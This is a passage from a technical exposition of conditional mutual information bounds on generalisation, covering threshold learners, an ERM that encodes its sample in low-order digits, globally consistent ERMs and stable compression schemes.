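| 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |

The outputs 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The algorithm is deterministic, so for this supersample the information is the entropy of the output:

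½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits, out of a possible 3.

An observer who sees the output 0.6 learns that 0.6 was chosen over 0.8, but nothing about the other two pairs. The output 0.7 reveals how two coins landed, because 0.7 must be in the sample and 0.6 can't be. The output 0.8 also reveals two, because it rules out both 0.6 and 0.7. None of these outputs reveals the coin for the pair (0.4, 0.9).

The information depends on how the examples are paired. If we swap 0.8 and 0.9, the outputs 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the algorithm reveals 1.75 bits. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that this algorithm reveals less than 2 bits for every supersample, regardless of size.

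### Why a low CMI implies generalisation

**Theorem (Steinke–Zakynthinou).** For every algorithm A and every distribution D,

|E[L(A(S)) − L̂(A(S))]| ≤ √( 2·CMI_D(A)/n ).

To prove it, fix a supersample and let h be the output. For any pattern of coins u, let g(h, u) be the error of h on the examples that u leaves out, minus its error on those that u selects. The actual coins U leave out the ghosts, which are independent of the output, so the average loss of h on them is an unbiased estimate of its true error. The average of g(h, U) over supersamples and coins therefore equals the expected gap in the theorem.

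Now let U′ be a fresh set of coins that played no part in training. Apply the Donsker–Varadhan inequality with P as the joint distribution of h and U, Q as that of h and U′, and f = t·g:

t · E[g(h, U)] ≤ I(h; U) + ln E[exp(t·g(h, U′))].

In the last term, h does not depend on the coins. As in the proof of uniform convergence, g(h, U′) is then an average of n terms σᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ is the difference between the losses on the two examples of pair i, and σᵢ is a random sign. For each term,

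E[exp(tσᵢaᵢ/n)] ≤ exp(t²aᵢ²/(2n²)) ≤ exp(t²/(2n²)).

Multiplying over the n pairs bounds the last term by t²/(2n). Dividing by t and averaging over supersamples gives

E[gap] ≤ CMI_D(A)/t + t/(2n),

and t = √(2n·CMI_D(A)) yields the theorem. Replacing g with −g covers the other direction.

For the same number of nats, the conditional bound is twice as large as the bound of Xu and Raginsky, because its proof uses the difference between two noisy averages instead of between an average and a fixed number. The unconditional bound is therefore smaller whenever the mutual information is less than four times the CMI. For the rule that outputs the smallest input with label 1, the unconditional bound is infinite when inputs are continuous. The rule's CMI is at most 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, which gives a conditional bound of 0.053 with 1,000 examples.

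### A sharper bound when the empirical error is zero

If the output never makes a mistake on the training sample, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that

E[L(A(S))] ≤ CMI_D(A)/(n ln 2).

With CMI in bits, the right-hand side is CMI divided by n. The paper's proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality again, but the 0-1 loss allows a more direct argument. The output is right on all training examples, so if it mislabels an example in some pair, that example must be the ghost. An observer who knows the supersample can therefore infer the coin for that pair. So if the output mislabels the ghost of pair i with probability pᵢ, it reveals at least pᵢ bits about coin i. Because the coins are independent, the output reveals at least the sum of the pᵢ about all of them together, whose average over supersamples is n times the expected true error.

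The argument uses only the output's losses on the supersample, as does evaluated CMI. It holds for each supersample separately, so the three-pair example can serve as a check. In that example, the algorithm mislabels 6 of the 24 ghosts in the table, a rate of 0.25. The sharper bound is 1.5/3 = 0.5, and the general theorem gives about 0.83.

When labels are fair coin tosses, the memorising algorithm's output reveals which example was chosen from every pair except those with two 0 labels, so its CMI is 0.75n bits. Its true error is 0.5. The sharper bound gives 0.75, and the general bound gives about 1.02, which is uninformative because an error can't exceed 1. The constant in the sharper bound can't be improved, because the bound is sometimes exact. If all labels are 1 and inputs are continuous, an algorithm whose output answers 1 only on the sampled inputs has a CMI of n bits, so the bound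 is 1, and its true error is also 1.

In the realizable setting, the sharper bound on the expected true error is 2/n for the rule that outputs the smallest input with label 1. With 1,000 examples, the bound is 0.2%, about twice the actual expected error for continuous inputs.

### Why neither bound holds with high probability

Both theorems concern averages, and a low average can hide rare disasters. The general theorem also lets positive and negative gaps cancel. Steinke and Zakynthinou rule out such cancelling with a bound on the squared gap, which implies

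P[ |L(A(S)) − L̂(A(S))| ≥ ε ] ≤ (3·CMI_D(A) + ln 3)/(nε²).

For a fixed CMI, this probability falls only like 1/n, whereas Hoeffding's bound falls exponentially. In the realizable setting, Markov's inequality bounds the probability that the true error is at least ε by the average true error divided by ε. With a CMI of 2 bits, this bound is at most 2/(nε). The table compares the sample sizes this gives for ε = 0.1 with those from the direct argument for consistent thresholds.

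| Tolerated failure probability δ | Examples needed, from CMI of 2 bits | Examples needed, direct argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 36 |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 73 |
| 0.000001 | 20,000,000 | 138 |

No better proof can remove this weakness for all algorithms. Suppose an algorithm outputs, with probability p, a classifier that encodes all n of its training examples and fits nothing else, and otherwise a fixed classifier. Its CMI is about pn bits. With 1,000 examples and p = 1/1,000, it reveals only about 1 bit on average but fails once in a thousand runs.

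Bassily and colleagues give a deterministic example. Inputs are uniform on a very large finite domain, and every label is 1. The algorithm has a list of about 2ⁿ/n random subsets, each containing half of the domain. If the whole sample lies in one of them, the algorithm returns the classifier that outputs 1 on that subset and 0 elsewhere, which has an empirical error of 0 and a true error of at least one half. Otherwise it returns the constant classifier 1. A sample lies in any given subset with probability about 2⁻ⁿ, so the algorithm fails with probability of order 1/n. Its output carries about n bits when it fails, so it carries a constant number of bits on average. Haghifam and colleagues note that this example also limits what CMI can guarantee, since CMI is never larger than mutual information.

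Steinke and Zakynthinou remark that repeating the training can almost always produce a high-probability guarantee. In the realizable setting, an algorithm with a CMI of 2 bits has a true error below 0.05 at least half the time when it trains on 80 examples. If it runs on twenty separate samples, the chance that every run has an error of 0.05 or more is at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The runs use 1,600 examples in total, and picking out a good classifier requires a further test sample.

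## An empirical risk minimiser that hides its sample in its output

For thresholds, the rule that outputs the smallest input with label 1 has a CMI of at most 2 bits. Steinke and Zakynthinou describe another ERM for the same class that encodes its training sample in the least significant digits of the threshold it outputs. Its CMI is close to the maximum of n bits, although the class has VC dimension 1 and the threshold predicts well.

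### What "VC dimension does not bound CMI" means

The exact claim is that no function f(d, n) has both of these properties:

- for each fixed d, f(d, n) grows more slowly than n
- CMI(A) ≤ f(d, n) for every class of VC dimension d and every ERM A for that class

For example, neither d log n nor d√n, with any constant in front, is a valid bound for every ERM.

CMI is at most n bits for any algorithm, whatever the VC dimension, so "unbounded" here means that CMI can grow in proportion to n.

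The claim concerns the worst ERM for a class, and other ERMs for the same class may reveal little about the sample. Hanneke and Wang (2026) note in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning* that the known CMI bound of order d log n needs a special ERM that breaks ties by a fixed ordering of the class. *On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes in the Realizable Case* (2020) shows that for some classes no proper learner has a CMI bounded by a function of d alone, but this result allows the CMI to grow as slowly as log n.

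Thresholds cover the case d = 1. For larger d, we can add d − 1 inputs to the domain and let the class label them in every possible way, independently of the threshold. The class then has VC dimension d, and an ERM can hide its sample in the threshold as before. This is impossible for d = 0, because a class of VC dimension 0 has only one member, so the ERM's output cannot depend on the sample.

### Storing the sample in the digits of a threshold

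Suppose that inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the true threshold is 0.5. Let a be the largest training input with label 0 and c the smallest with label 1. Every threshold t with a < t ≤ c classifies the sample without error. Steinke and Zakynthinou point out that an algorithm can choose a t in this range whose low-order binary digits encode the whole dataset.

1. Take the midpoint of the gap and round it down to 40 binary digits.
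2. Take the first b binary digits of each training input as its fingerprint.
3. Write the n fingerprints, in the order of the sample, after the 40th digit, and output the resulting number t.

Rounding lowers the midpoint by less than 2⁻⁴⁰, and the fingerprints add back less than 2⁻⁴⁰. So t stays inside the gap whenever the gap is at least 2⁻³⁹ wide. If the gap is narrower, the algorithm outputs c and stores nothing. This requires a training input within 2⁻³⁹ of 0.5 on each side, which for n = 1,000 has a probability of at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. (For samples of many billions, the fingerprints would have to start at a later digit.)

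If one of the labels doesn't occur in the sample, the algorithm uses 0 in place of a, or 2 in place of c. If no threshold fits the sample, the best thresholds fill one or more gaps between neighbouring inputs, and the algorithm uses the leftmost gap. Its output therefore has the lowest possible empirical error on every sample, so the algorithm is an ERM.

Such an algorithm stores fingerprints of its inputs in its output, and an observer who holds the supersample can work out the coins from them. Haghifam and colleagues describe this as encoding the coins in the low-order bits of the output, but the algorithm can't encode them directly, because the coins and the ghosts exist only in the analysis.

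### The three pairs again

The supersample (0.2, 0.7), (0.4, 0.9), (0.6, 0.8) from the previous section is small enough that we can show every case. With so few inputs, we need only four leading digits and two-digit fingerprints. The fingerprint is 00 for inputs below 0.25, 01 for inputs from 0.25 up to 0.5, 10 for inputs from 0.5 up to 0.75, and 11 for inputs above that.

| Training inputs | Leading digits | Fingerprints | Output threshold | Ghosts mislabelled |
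|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 1000 | 00 01 10 | 0.506 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 1001 | 00 01 11 | 0.569 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 | 0110 | 00 11 10 | 0.389 | 1 |
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 | 1000 | 00 11 11 | 0.515 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 | 1000 | 10 01 10 | 0.537 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 | 1000 | 10 01 11 | 0.538 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 | 0100 | 10 11 10 | 0.295 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 | 0101 | 10 11 11 | 0.358 | 1 |

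An observer who sees the threshold 0.389 writes it in binary as 0.0110001110, drops the first four digits and reads the rest in pairs as 00, 11, 10. Each pair gives the first two binary digits of a sample point, so the first point is 0.2 rather than 0.7, the second is 0.9 rather than 0.4, and the third is 0.6 rather than 0.8. The observer has now recovered all three coins. The eight samples lead to eight different thresholds, so the algorithm reveals 3 bits, the most possible.

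On the same supersample, the rule that outputs the smallest training input with label 1 revealed 1.5 bits and mislabelled 6 of the 24 ghosts. The hiding algorithm revealed twice as much but mislabelled only 3. It is more accurate because it starts from the midpoint of the gap, and the stored digits change its output too little to remove that advantage.

### Nearly one bit per example

For a random supersample, decoding fails only in pairs whose two inputs have the same fingerprint. The first b binary digits of a uniform input are b fair coin tosses, so this happens with probability 2⁻ᵇ. In every other pair, t determines the coin. Since the coins are independent, each of these pairs contributes a full bit, and

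CMI_D(A) ≥ n(1 − 2⁻ᵇ) bits, approximately.

The total is approximate because rare samples have a very narrow gap. For n = 1,000, these samples lower the total by less than 10⁻¹⁴ bits.

| Fingerprint length b | CMI for n = 1,000, at least | Binary digits in t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 bits | 1,040 |
| 4 | 937.5 bits | 4,040 |
| 10 | 999.02 bits | 10,040 |
| 20 | 999.999 bits | 20,040 |

The distribution-free CMI, which uses the worst-case supersample, reaches exactly n bits even when b = 1. If the inputs are well spaced and each pair has one input below 0.5 and one above, the first binary digit always distinguishes the two.

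The method doesn't depend on the order of the sample either. An algorithm that ignores the order can store the fingerprints from smallest to largest, provided each is long enough to identify its input among all 2n candidates. With 40-bit fingerprints and n = 1,000, the probability that any two of the 2,000 inputs share a fingerprint is about two in a million.

*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (2023) attributes the unbounded mutual information of threshold learners to the numerical precision they need. The hiding algorithm uses the same precision to make every example recognisable, so conditioning on the supersample no longer keeps the information small.

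### Learning is unharmed

The hiding algorithm makes no mistakes on a realizable sample, except on events of probability zero, so its true error is at most the probability that a fresh input falls between a and c. As for any consistent threshold, the part of this gap on one side of the true threshold has probability above s in at most a fraction (1 − s)ⁿ of samples. Integrating over s from 0 to 1 shows that each side has an expected probability of at most 1/(n + 1). Therefore

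E[L(A(S))] ≤ 2/(n + 1).

With 1,000 examples, this is about 0.2%. For uniform inputs, the true value is closer to 0.05%, because the threshold sits almost exactly in the middle of the gap. The earlier high-probability guarantee for consistent thresholds also holds, whatever the threshold's far digits are.

The CMI bounds do not reflect this accuracy. With b = 10 and n = 1,000, the CMI is at least about 692 nats, so the general theorem's bound on the expected gap between true and empirical error is at least 1.18. The sharper bound for algorithms with zero empirical error is at least 0.999. More data does not tighten either bound, because CMI grows in proportion to n.

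### The argument step by step

The argument against a general bound has four steps.

1. Thresholds on the real line have VC dimension 1.
2. The hiding algorithm is an ERM for thresholds.
3. For uniform inputs, it has a CMI of at least about n(1 − 2⁻ᵇ) bits, and b can be as large as we like.
4. So if f(1, n) bounds the CMI of every ERM for every class of VC dimension 1, then f(1, n) is at least n.

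Since n is a valid bound for every algorithm anyway, knowing that the VC dimension is 1 gives no improvement at all.

Step 3 and the bound on the expected true error are also enough to show that a low CMI, though sufficient for generalisation, is not necessary. The hiding algorithm generalises even though its CMI is almost n bits.

Neither conclusion conflicts with uniform convergence, which holds for any rule that picks a threshold.

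### Whether a contrived algorithm matters

This tie-breaking rule has to be designed deliberately. An ERM that outputs the exact midpoint of the gap reveals at most 4 bits, because the midpoint depends only on a and c, each of which reveals at most 2 bits. So the example gives no reason to expect ordinary threshold learners to reveal much. It shows that a theorem about CMI must assume more than that the learner is an ERM for a class of low VC dimension. The extra assumption could be a condition on tie-breaking.

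CMI can also be high without deliberate encoding. Haghifam and colleagues use the class from the coupon collector example, which has the constant 0 and one single-input classifier for each input. Suppose there are N equally likely inputs, all with label 0, and an algorithm releases the list of all classifiers that fit the sample. The list includes the single-input classifier of every input missing from the sample. In each pair, the training input's classifier is therefore absent, and the ghost's is present unless the ghost input also occurs in the sample. The list reveals each pair's coin with probability (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this is about 37% if N = 1,000 and 99.9% if N = 1,000,000. The algorithm is not an ERM, because it outputs a list rather than a single classifier.

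In high dimensions, an average can reveal its sample. *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) analyses a learner that minimises a simple regularised loss by outputting the mean of its n training vectors. Suppose each vector has k coordinates, each equal to 1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. The inner product of the mean with a training vector is the sum of exactly 1/n from that vector and noise of about 1/√(nk) from the others. The inner product with a ghost is only noise. If k = 64n, the noise is an eighth of the signal, and an observer who compares a training vector with its ghost and picks the one with the larger inner product is wrong in fewer than one pair in ten million. The CMI is therefore almost n bits.

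In some problems of this kind, every accurate learner reveals a lot about its sample. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) constructs such a problem, in which the learner chooses a vector of parameters to minimise an average convex loss. Every learner whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum has, for some distribution, a CMI of at least order 1/ε². The smallest sample from which learning is possible is also of order 1/ε², so at this sample size the learner reveals a constant fraction of the coins and the CMI bound on the gap does not approach zero. Yueksel proves a similar result for a family of linear predictors, in which even the differences between the two losses in each pair carry information of order n bits. The gap between true and empirical loss is nevertheless at most of order 1/√n.

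In these results, the number of dimensions is at least proportional to n, so halfspaces in the same space would have a VC dimension of order n or more. The results are good evidence that high information and good generalisation often occur together, but they don't show that a natural ERM for a class of fixed VC dimension reveals much about its sample.

### Finite precision

A computer can't output a real number with unlimited digits. Steinke and Zakynthinou note that CMI is at most the entropy of the output, which is at most the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. A threshold stored in 64 bits can therefore reveal at most 64 bits, however large the sample is. The general CMI theorem then bounds the expected gap by 0.30 for 1,000 examples and by 0.0094 for a million.

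So for any fixed number format, CMI stops growing as n increases, and the claim that it grows in proportion to n fails. The cap comes from the number format, not from the VC dimension. Thresholds with 64 bits and thresholds with 10,040 bits both have VC dimension 1, but the first are too short to store fingerprints of 1,000 examples and the second are long enough. Even 64 bits can expose a small sample. After 40 leading bits, the remaining 24 can store one-bit fingerprints of 24 examples, which reveal at least about 12 of the 24 coins.

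The cap is also far too high to help with large models. At 32 bits per parameter, the network with 45 million parameters mentioned earlier takes up 1.44 billion bits, or 24,000 for each of the 60,000 MNIST training images. Ten-bit fingerprints of all the images would fit into the last bit of 600,000 parameters, about 1.3% of them. This example does not apply to classes of low VC dimension, since the network's VC dimension is enormous, but it shows that output size alone rarely rules out hidden data in practice.

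Ordinary training seems to make little use of the extra digits. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small language models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, and measured how far each trained model could compress its training data. As the dataset grew, the number of bits stored levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter, so the figure depends on the set-up.

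These measurements can't rule out hidden data, though. Morris and colleagues calculate compression from the probabilities that a model assigns to its training sequences, so they would miss data stored in digits that have no noticeable effect on those probabilities.

### Digits that hardly affect predictions

Truncating the hiding algorithm's threshold to 40 digits changes the label of a fresh uniform input with probability below 10⁻¹², so the stored sample has almost no effect on the classifier's behaviour on typical data. One can reasonably object that a measure of generalisation should ignore the discarded digits, and that CMI gives a useless bound here because it measures the written form of the classifier.

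Rounding the output before measuring its CMI does repair the bound in this example. After rounding, the threshold depends only on a and c, so its CMI falls from 999 bits to at most 4. The general theorem then bounds the expected gap for the rounded threshold by 0.075 with 1,000 examples. The original threshold has almost the same true and empirical errors, so its expected gap is at most 0.075 plus about one trillionth.

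Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi turn this idea into a general method in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025). They project the output onto a random space of much lower dimension and round the result. They then bound the original output's gap between true and empirical loss by a term that depends on the CMI of the compressed version, plus the change in the gap that the compression causes. For the problems of Attias and colleagues, where the ordinary CMI bound stays constant, the new bound shrinks like 1/√n. The compressed version only has to preserve the gap, and its true loss may be higher, so this result is consistent with the finding that accurate learners must reveal a lot.

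The objection is therefore right that raw CMI doesn't explain why this algorithm generalises. But rounding doesn't lower the CMI of the original output, and the unrounded threshold still reveals information about the sample to anyone who receives it. A good rounding rule also depends on the problem, since a fixed grid fails when the inputs lie too close together.

Someone who can query the classifier on inputs of their choice, with as many digits as they like, can recover the hidden digits by using bisection to find t. They submit 0.5, learn from the answer which half contains t, submit the midpoint of that half, and continue. Each answer yields one more binary digit, so 10,040 queries are enough to recover all the fingerprints for n = 1,000 and b = 10. By contrast, the classifier's losses on the 2n examples of the supersample reveal little, because thresholds can label those examples in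 at most 2n + 1 ways.

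## Empirical risk minimisers that reveal little

The hiding algorithm can store its sample in its output because the definition of ERM doesn't specify how to choose among tied minimisers. Steinke and Zakynthinou found a condition on tie-breaking that prevents this, and proved that every class of finite VC dimension has an ERM that meets it. The resulting bound on CMI grows only as log n. Other arguments give bounds that don't grow with n for some algorithms and some classes.

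### Global consistency

Let A be a deterministic algorithm that accepts samples of any size, and let h be its output on some sample. Relabel the inputs in that sample to agree with h, and add any further inputs, again with the labels that h gives them. A is globally consistent if its output on every such new sample is still h. In symbols, if A(x, y) = h and the list x′ contains every input in x, then

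A(x′, h(x′)) = h.

The new sample only confirms the classifier that the algorithm had already chosen, so there is no reason to switch.

The rule that outputs the smallest input with label 1 has this property. If its output is c, every added input gets label 1 if it is at least c and label 0 otherwise, so c is still the smallest input with label 1.

The hiding algorithm does not have this property. In the three-pair example, its output for the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 was about 0.5059, or 0.1000 00 01 10 in binary. If we add the input 0.7 with the label 1, which agrees with this threshold, the gap still runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and the leading digits stay the same. But the algorithm appends a fourth fingerprint, 10, and the output becomes about 0.5063. Listing the same three inputs in a different order also changes the output. Storing the fingerprints in sorted order would remove the dependence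 on input order, but an added example would still add digits.

An algorithm can reveal little without being globally consistent. For example, the midpoint rule places the threshold for the gap between 0.4 and 0.6 at 0.5. If we add the input 0.55, which this threshold labels 1, the rule moves the threshold to 0.475. The rule therefore violates global consistency, although it never reveals more than 4 bits.

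### A bound for every class of finite VC dimension

**Theorem (Steinke–Zakynthinou).** Every class of VC dimension d has an ERM A such that, for every n,

CMI(A) ≤ d ln n + 2 nats.

The theorem concerns the distribution-free CMI, so it holds for every supersample, including those with noisy labels. The proof first shows that a globally consistent algorithm has few possible outputs on any supersample, then constructs a globally consistent ERM.

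Fix a supersample with inputs x̃₁, …, x̃₂ₙ, and suppose that some pattern of coins leads to the output h. Relabel the n training inputs by h, and add the n ghost inputs, also labelled by h. By global consistency, the algorithm still outputs h on this enlarged sample. The enlarged sample consists of the 2n fixed inputs and their labels under h, so those labels determine h. The algorithm therefore has at most one possible output for each labelling of the 2n inputs, and at most τ(2n) outputs in total. Since the algorithm is deterministic, the information it reveals equals the entropy of its output, which is at most ln τ(2n).

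The rest is the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Multiplying each term C(2n, i) in its sum by nᵈ⁻ⁱ, which is at least 1, gives

τ(2n) ≤ nᵈ Σ C(2n, i) n⁻ⁱ ≤ nᵈ(1 + 1/n)²ⁿ ≤ e²nᵈ,

and the logarithm of the right-hand side is d ln n + 2.

The ERM uses a well-ordering of the class, which is an order in which every nonempty subset has a least element. Among the classifiers with the lowest empirical error, the ERM outputs the one that comes first in this order. At least one such classifier always exists, because the empirical error on n examples can only be 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1.

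To check that this ERM is globally consistent, let h be its output on a sample (x, y), and let h′ be its output on an enlarged sample (x′, h(x′)). Since h makes no mistakes on the enlarged sample, neither does h′, so they agree on all of x′. Both were candidates there, so h′ comes no later than h in the order. They also agree on the original inputs x, so they have the same empirical error on (x, y) and were both candidates there too. Thus h comes no later than h′, and therefore h = h′.

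For d = 1 and n = 1,000, the bound is 8.9 nats, or about 13 bits out of a possible 1,000. The general CMI theorem then limits the expected gap between true and empirical error to 0.13. If the problem is realizable, the expected true error is at most 0.013.

For larger d, it is better to skip the rounding to e²nᵈ and use the earlier form of the Sauer–Shelah bound, (2en/d)ᵈ.

| VC dimension d | Examples n | d ln n + 2, in bits | log₂ of (2en/d)ᵈ | Maximum CMI, in bits |
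|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 102.5 | 90.9 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 999.5 | 576 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,996 | 1,573 | 1,000,000 |

In the third row, the theorem as stated gives a bound only slightly below the trivial one of n bits, while the other form gives a bound more than 40% below n.

Hanneke and Wang explain that global consistency helps because the output has the same entropy as its predictions on the supersample. Two possible outputs that label the 2n inputs identically must be the same classifier, so there are no further digits in which to encode information.

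### Which order to use

Ernst Zermelo proved in 1904 that every set has a well-ordering. His theorem is equivalent to the axiom of choice, the assumption that one can pick a member from each of infinitely many sets at once, even without a rule for doing so. The usual order of the real numbers is not a well-ordering, since the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 have no smallest member. No formula describes a well-ordering of all real numbers. Steinke and Zakynthinou use Zermelo's theorem because they assume nothing about the class except its VC dimension. For a finite computer, they suggest putting classifiers in the lexicographic (dictionary) order of their binary representations.

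The proof needs a least element only in each set of tied minimisers, so for familiar classes one can often write down a suitable order without the axiom. For thresholds, if the class includes the constant 0 as a threshold at infinity, one can reverse the usual order and pick the largest minimiser. A largest minimiser exists because the empirical error is constant from just above one sampled input up to and including the next. On realizable samples, this ERM sets the threshold at the smallest input with label 1.

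An empirical risk minimiser can also prefer thresholds with few binary digits, roughly the opposite of what the hiding algorithm does. Suppose that the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the thresholds between 0 and 2, and that the thresholds are ordered by the number of digits after the binary point, then by size. In the three-pair example, six of the eight training samples give the threshold 0.5, and the two without any 0 labels give the threshold 0. The output carries 0.81 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for the smallest input with label 1 and 3 bits for the hiding algorithm. The example favours this rule, because the true threshold happens to be 0.5.

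The order can greatly affect how much the ERM reveals. Suppose all labels are 0 in the coupon collector example, where the class contains the constant 0 and one single-input classifier for each of N equally likely inputs. If the constant 0 comes first, the ERM always outputs it and reveals nothing. If it comes last, after the single-input classifiers in numerical order, the ERM outputs the classifier that is 1 only at the lowest-numbered input missing from the sample.

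With N = 230 and n = 1,000, at least one input is missing from the sample about 95% of the time, so the expected true error is about 0.41%. In the realizable setting, n times the expected true error can't exceed the CMI in bits, so this ERM reveals at least 4.1 bits. If N is about 2n/ln n, the same calculation gives a lower bound of roughly (ln n)/2 bits. So global consistency alone does not keep the CMI bounded as n grows, even for a class of VC dimension 1.

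Haghifam and colleagues point out that, under an arbitrary well-ordering, the least element may not be a measurable classifier. They suggest designing the order by hand or working with a countable domain. The earlier counterexample by de Arruda Campos and colleagues shows how serious the problem can be. Its algorithm breaks ties by a well-ordering and has at most 2n + 1 possible outputs on any supersample of 2n points, so it reveals little, yet its true error can be 1. The theorem that a low CMI implies generalisation does not apply, because some of the probabilities in its proof don't exist.

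### Why the smallest positive example reveals less than two bits

If all the labellings were equally likely, the entropy of the output would be the logarithm of their number. For thresholds on 1,000 examples, this is log₂ 2,001, or about 11 bits. In the realizable setting, the outputs of the rule that picks the smallest input with label 1 are far from equally likely, and Steinke and Zakynthinou use this to prove the 2-bit bound.

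Fix a supersample and let t₁ < t₂ < t₃ < … be its inputs with label 1. (Repeated values only lower the entropy.) The training sample contains t₁ with probability 1/2, and then the output is t₁. Otherwise, the output is t₂ if the sample contains it. If t₁ and t₂ belong to different pairs, their coins are independent, so the output is t₂ with probability 1/4. If they are partners, the sample contains exactly one of them, so the output is t₂ with probability 1/2 and is never a later input.

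Continuing in this way, the output is tⱼ with probability 2⁻ʲ until we reach the first input tₖ whose partner has already appeared. That input takes all the remaining probability, 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. If there is no such input, the constant 0 takes its place at the end of the list. It is like tossing a coin until it lands heads, with a limit on the number of tosses. The entropy in bits is

Σ j·2⁻ʲ + (k − 1)·2⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = 2 − 2²⁻ᵏ,

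where the sum runs over j from 1 to k − 1. This is less than 2 for every k.

In the three-pair example, the inputs with label 1 are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The partner of 0.8 is 0.6, which has already appeared, so k = 3 and the formula gives 1.5 bits, as we found by listing all the cases.

### Compression schemes

The threshold rule reveals little partly because its output depends on a single example. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced a general version of this idea in 1986. A compression scheme of size r keeps r examples from the sample and reconstructs a classifier from those alone. Steinke and Zakynthinou note that the kept examples are r of the 2n in the supersample, so there are at most (2n)ʳ possibilities and

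CMI ≤ r ln(2n) nats.

For r = 1 and n = 1,000 this is 11 bits, so the bound for general schemes again includes a factor of log n. Haghifam and colleagues explain that this factor is sometimes unavoidable, because some compression schemes have an expected true error of order r(log n)/n.

The ERM whose classifier predicts 1 at the lowest-numbered missing input shows how this happens. When all labels are 0 and the lowest missing input is 5, the example with input 4 is enough to reconstruct the classifier that predicts 1 at 5. This is a compression scheme of size 1, but the output still depends on the other examples. If we delete the examples with input 1, the lowest missing input becomes 1 and the classifier changes.

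A compression scheme is stable if deleting examples it did not keep never changes its output, and if the kept set does not depend on the order of the sample. Keeping only the smallest input with label 1 gives a stable scheme of size 1, since deleting any other example leaves that input the smallest. Global consistency, in contrast, is about adding examples, so the ERM in the last paragraph can be globally consistent without being stable.

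**Theorem (Haghifam and colleagues).** A stable compression scheme of size r has a CMI of at most 2r bits for every realizable distribution and every n ≥ r.

For each pair i, the proof considers an observer who knows the supersample, the output and every coin except the i-th. The n coins have a total entropy of n bits. By the chain rule, and because extra knowledge never raises entropy, the entropy of all the coins given the supersample and the output is at least the sum of the entropies of the individual coins, each given what its observer knows. CMI is therefore at most the sum, over all pairs, of the information that the observer gets about the missing coin.

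For pair i, only two training samples are possible, and they differ in one example. The observer learns nothing about the coin from the output if both samples lead to the same classifier, and at most 1 bit if they don't. So we need to bound the probability that the two classifiers differ.

Merge the two samples into one sample of n + 1 examples, which contains both members of pair i, and apply the scheme to it. If it keeps neither member of the pair, then by stability we can delete either of them without changing the output. Both original samples therefore lead to the same classifier. The n + 1 examples are independent draws from one distribution and the scheme ignores their order, so it keeps any given one with probability at most r/(n + 1). The probability that it keeps at least one member of the pair is then at most 2r/(n + 1). Adding this up over n pairs gives

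CMI ≤ 2rn/(n + 1) < 2r bits.

For r = 1, the theorem gives 2 bits, matching our separate calculation for thresholds. Its most important application is to support vector machines. In k dimensions, at most k + 1 examples, called the support vectors, are enough to determine the boundary farthest from the data. Deleting any other example does not move the boundary, so a support vector machine is a stable scheme of size k + 1 and reveals at most 2(k + 1) bits.

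In ten dimensions, this bound is 22 bits for any sample size. The general theorem with d = 11 and n = 1,000 allows about 112 bits. Dividing 2(k + 1) by n gives the bound quoted earlier on the expected true error of support vector machines.

### When information and error go together

Haghifam and colleagues use the same one-pair-at-a-time argument for an ERM that breaks ties by a fixed well-ordering. Suppose again that two training samples differ only in which member of pair i they contain, and let h₀ and h₁ be the ERM's outputs on them. If each output also correctly labels the member missing from its own sample, both classifiers fit both samples. The ERM always picks the earliest classifier in the ordering that fits its sample, so h₀ and h₁ must be the same.

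So the output can reveal coin i only if h₀ or h₁ mislabels its ghost, and the probability of that is at most twice the expected true error. Together with the sharper CMI theorem, this gives, for every realizable distribution,

n·E[L(A(S))] ≤ CMI_D(A) ≤ 2n·E[L(A(S))],

with CMI in bits. For these ERMs, the information revealed and the expected error determine each other up to a factor of 2. Whatever reduces the error also limits what the output can reveal.

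The argument works for each supersample separately if we replace the true error with the error on the ghosts. In the three-pair example, the ERM that prefers few binary digits mislabels 4 of the 24 ghosts, so it must reveal between 0.5 and 1 bit, and it reveals 0.81. The hiding algorithm mislabels only 3 of the 24 but reveals 3 bits, whereas an ERM with a fixed order and the same error rate could reveal at most 0.75 bits.

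### The star number

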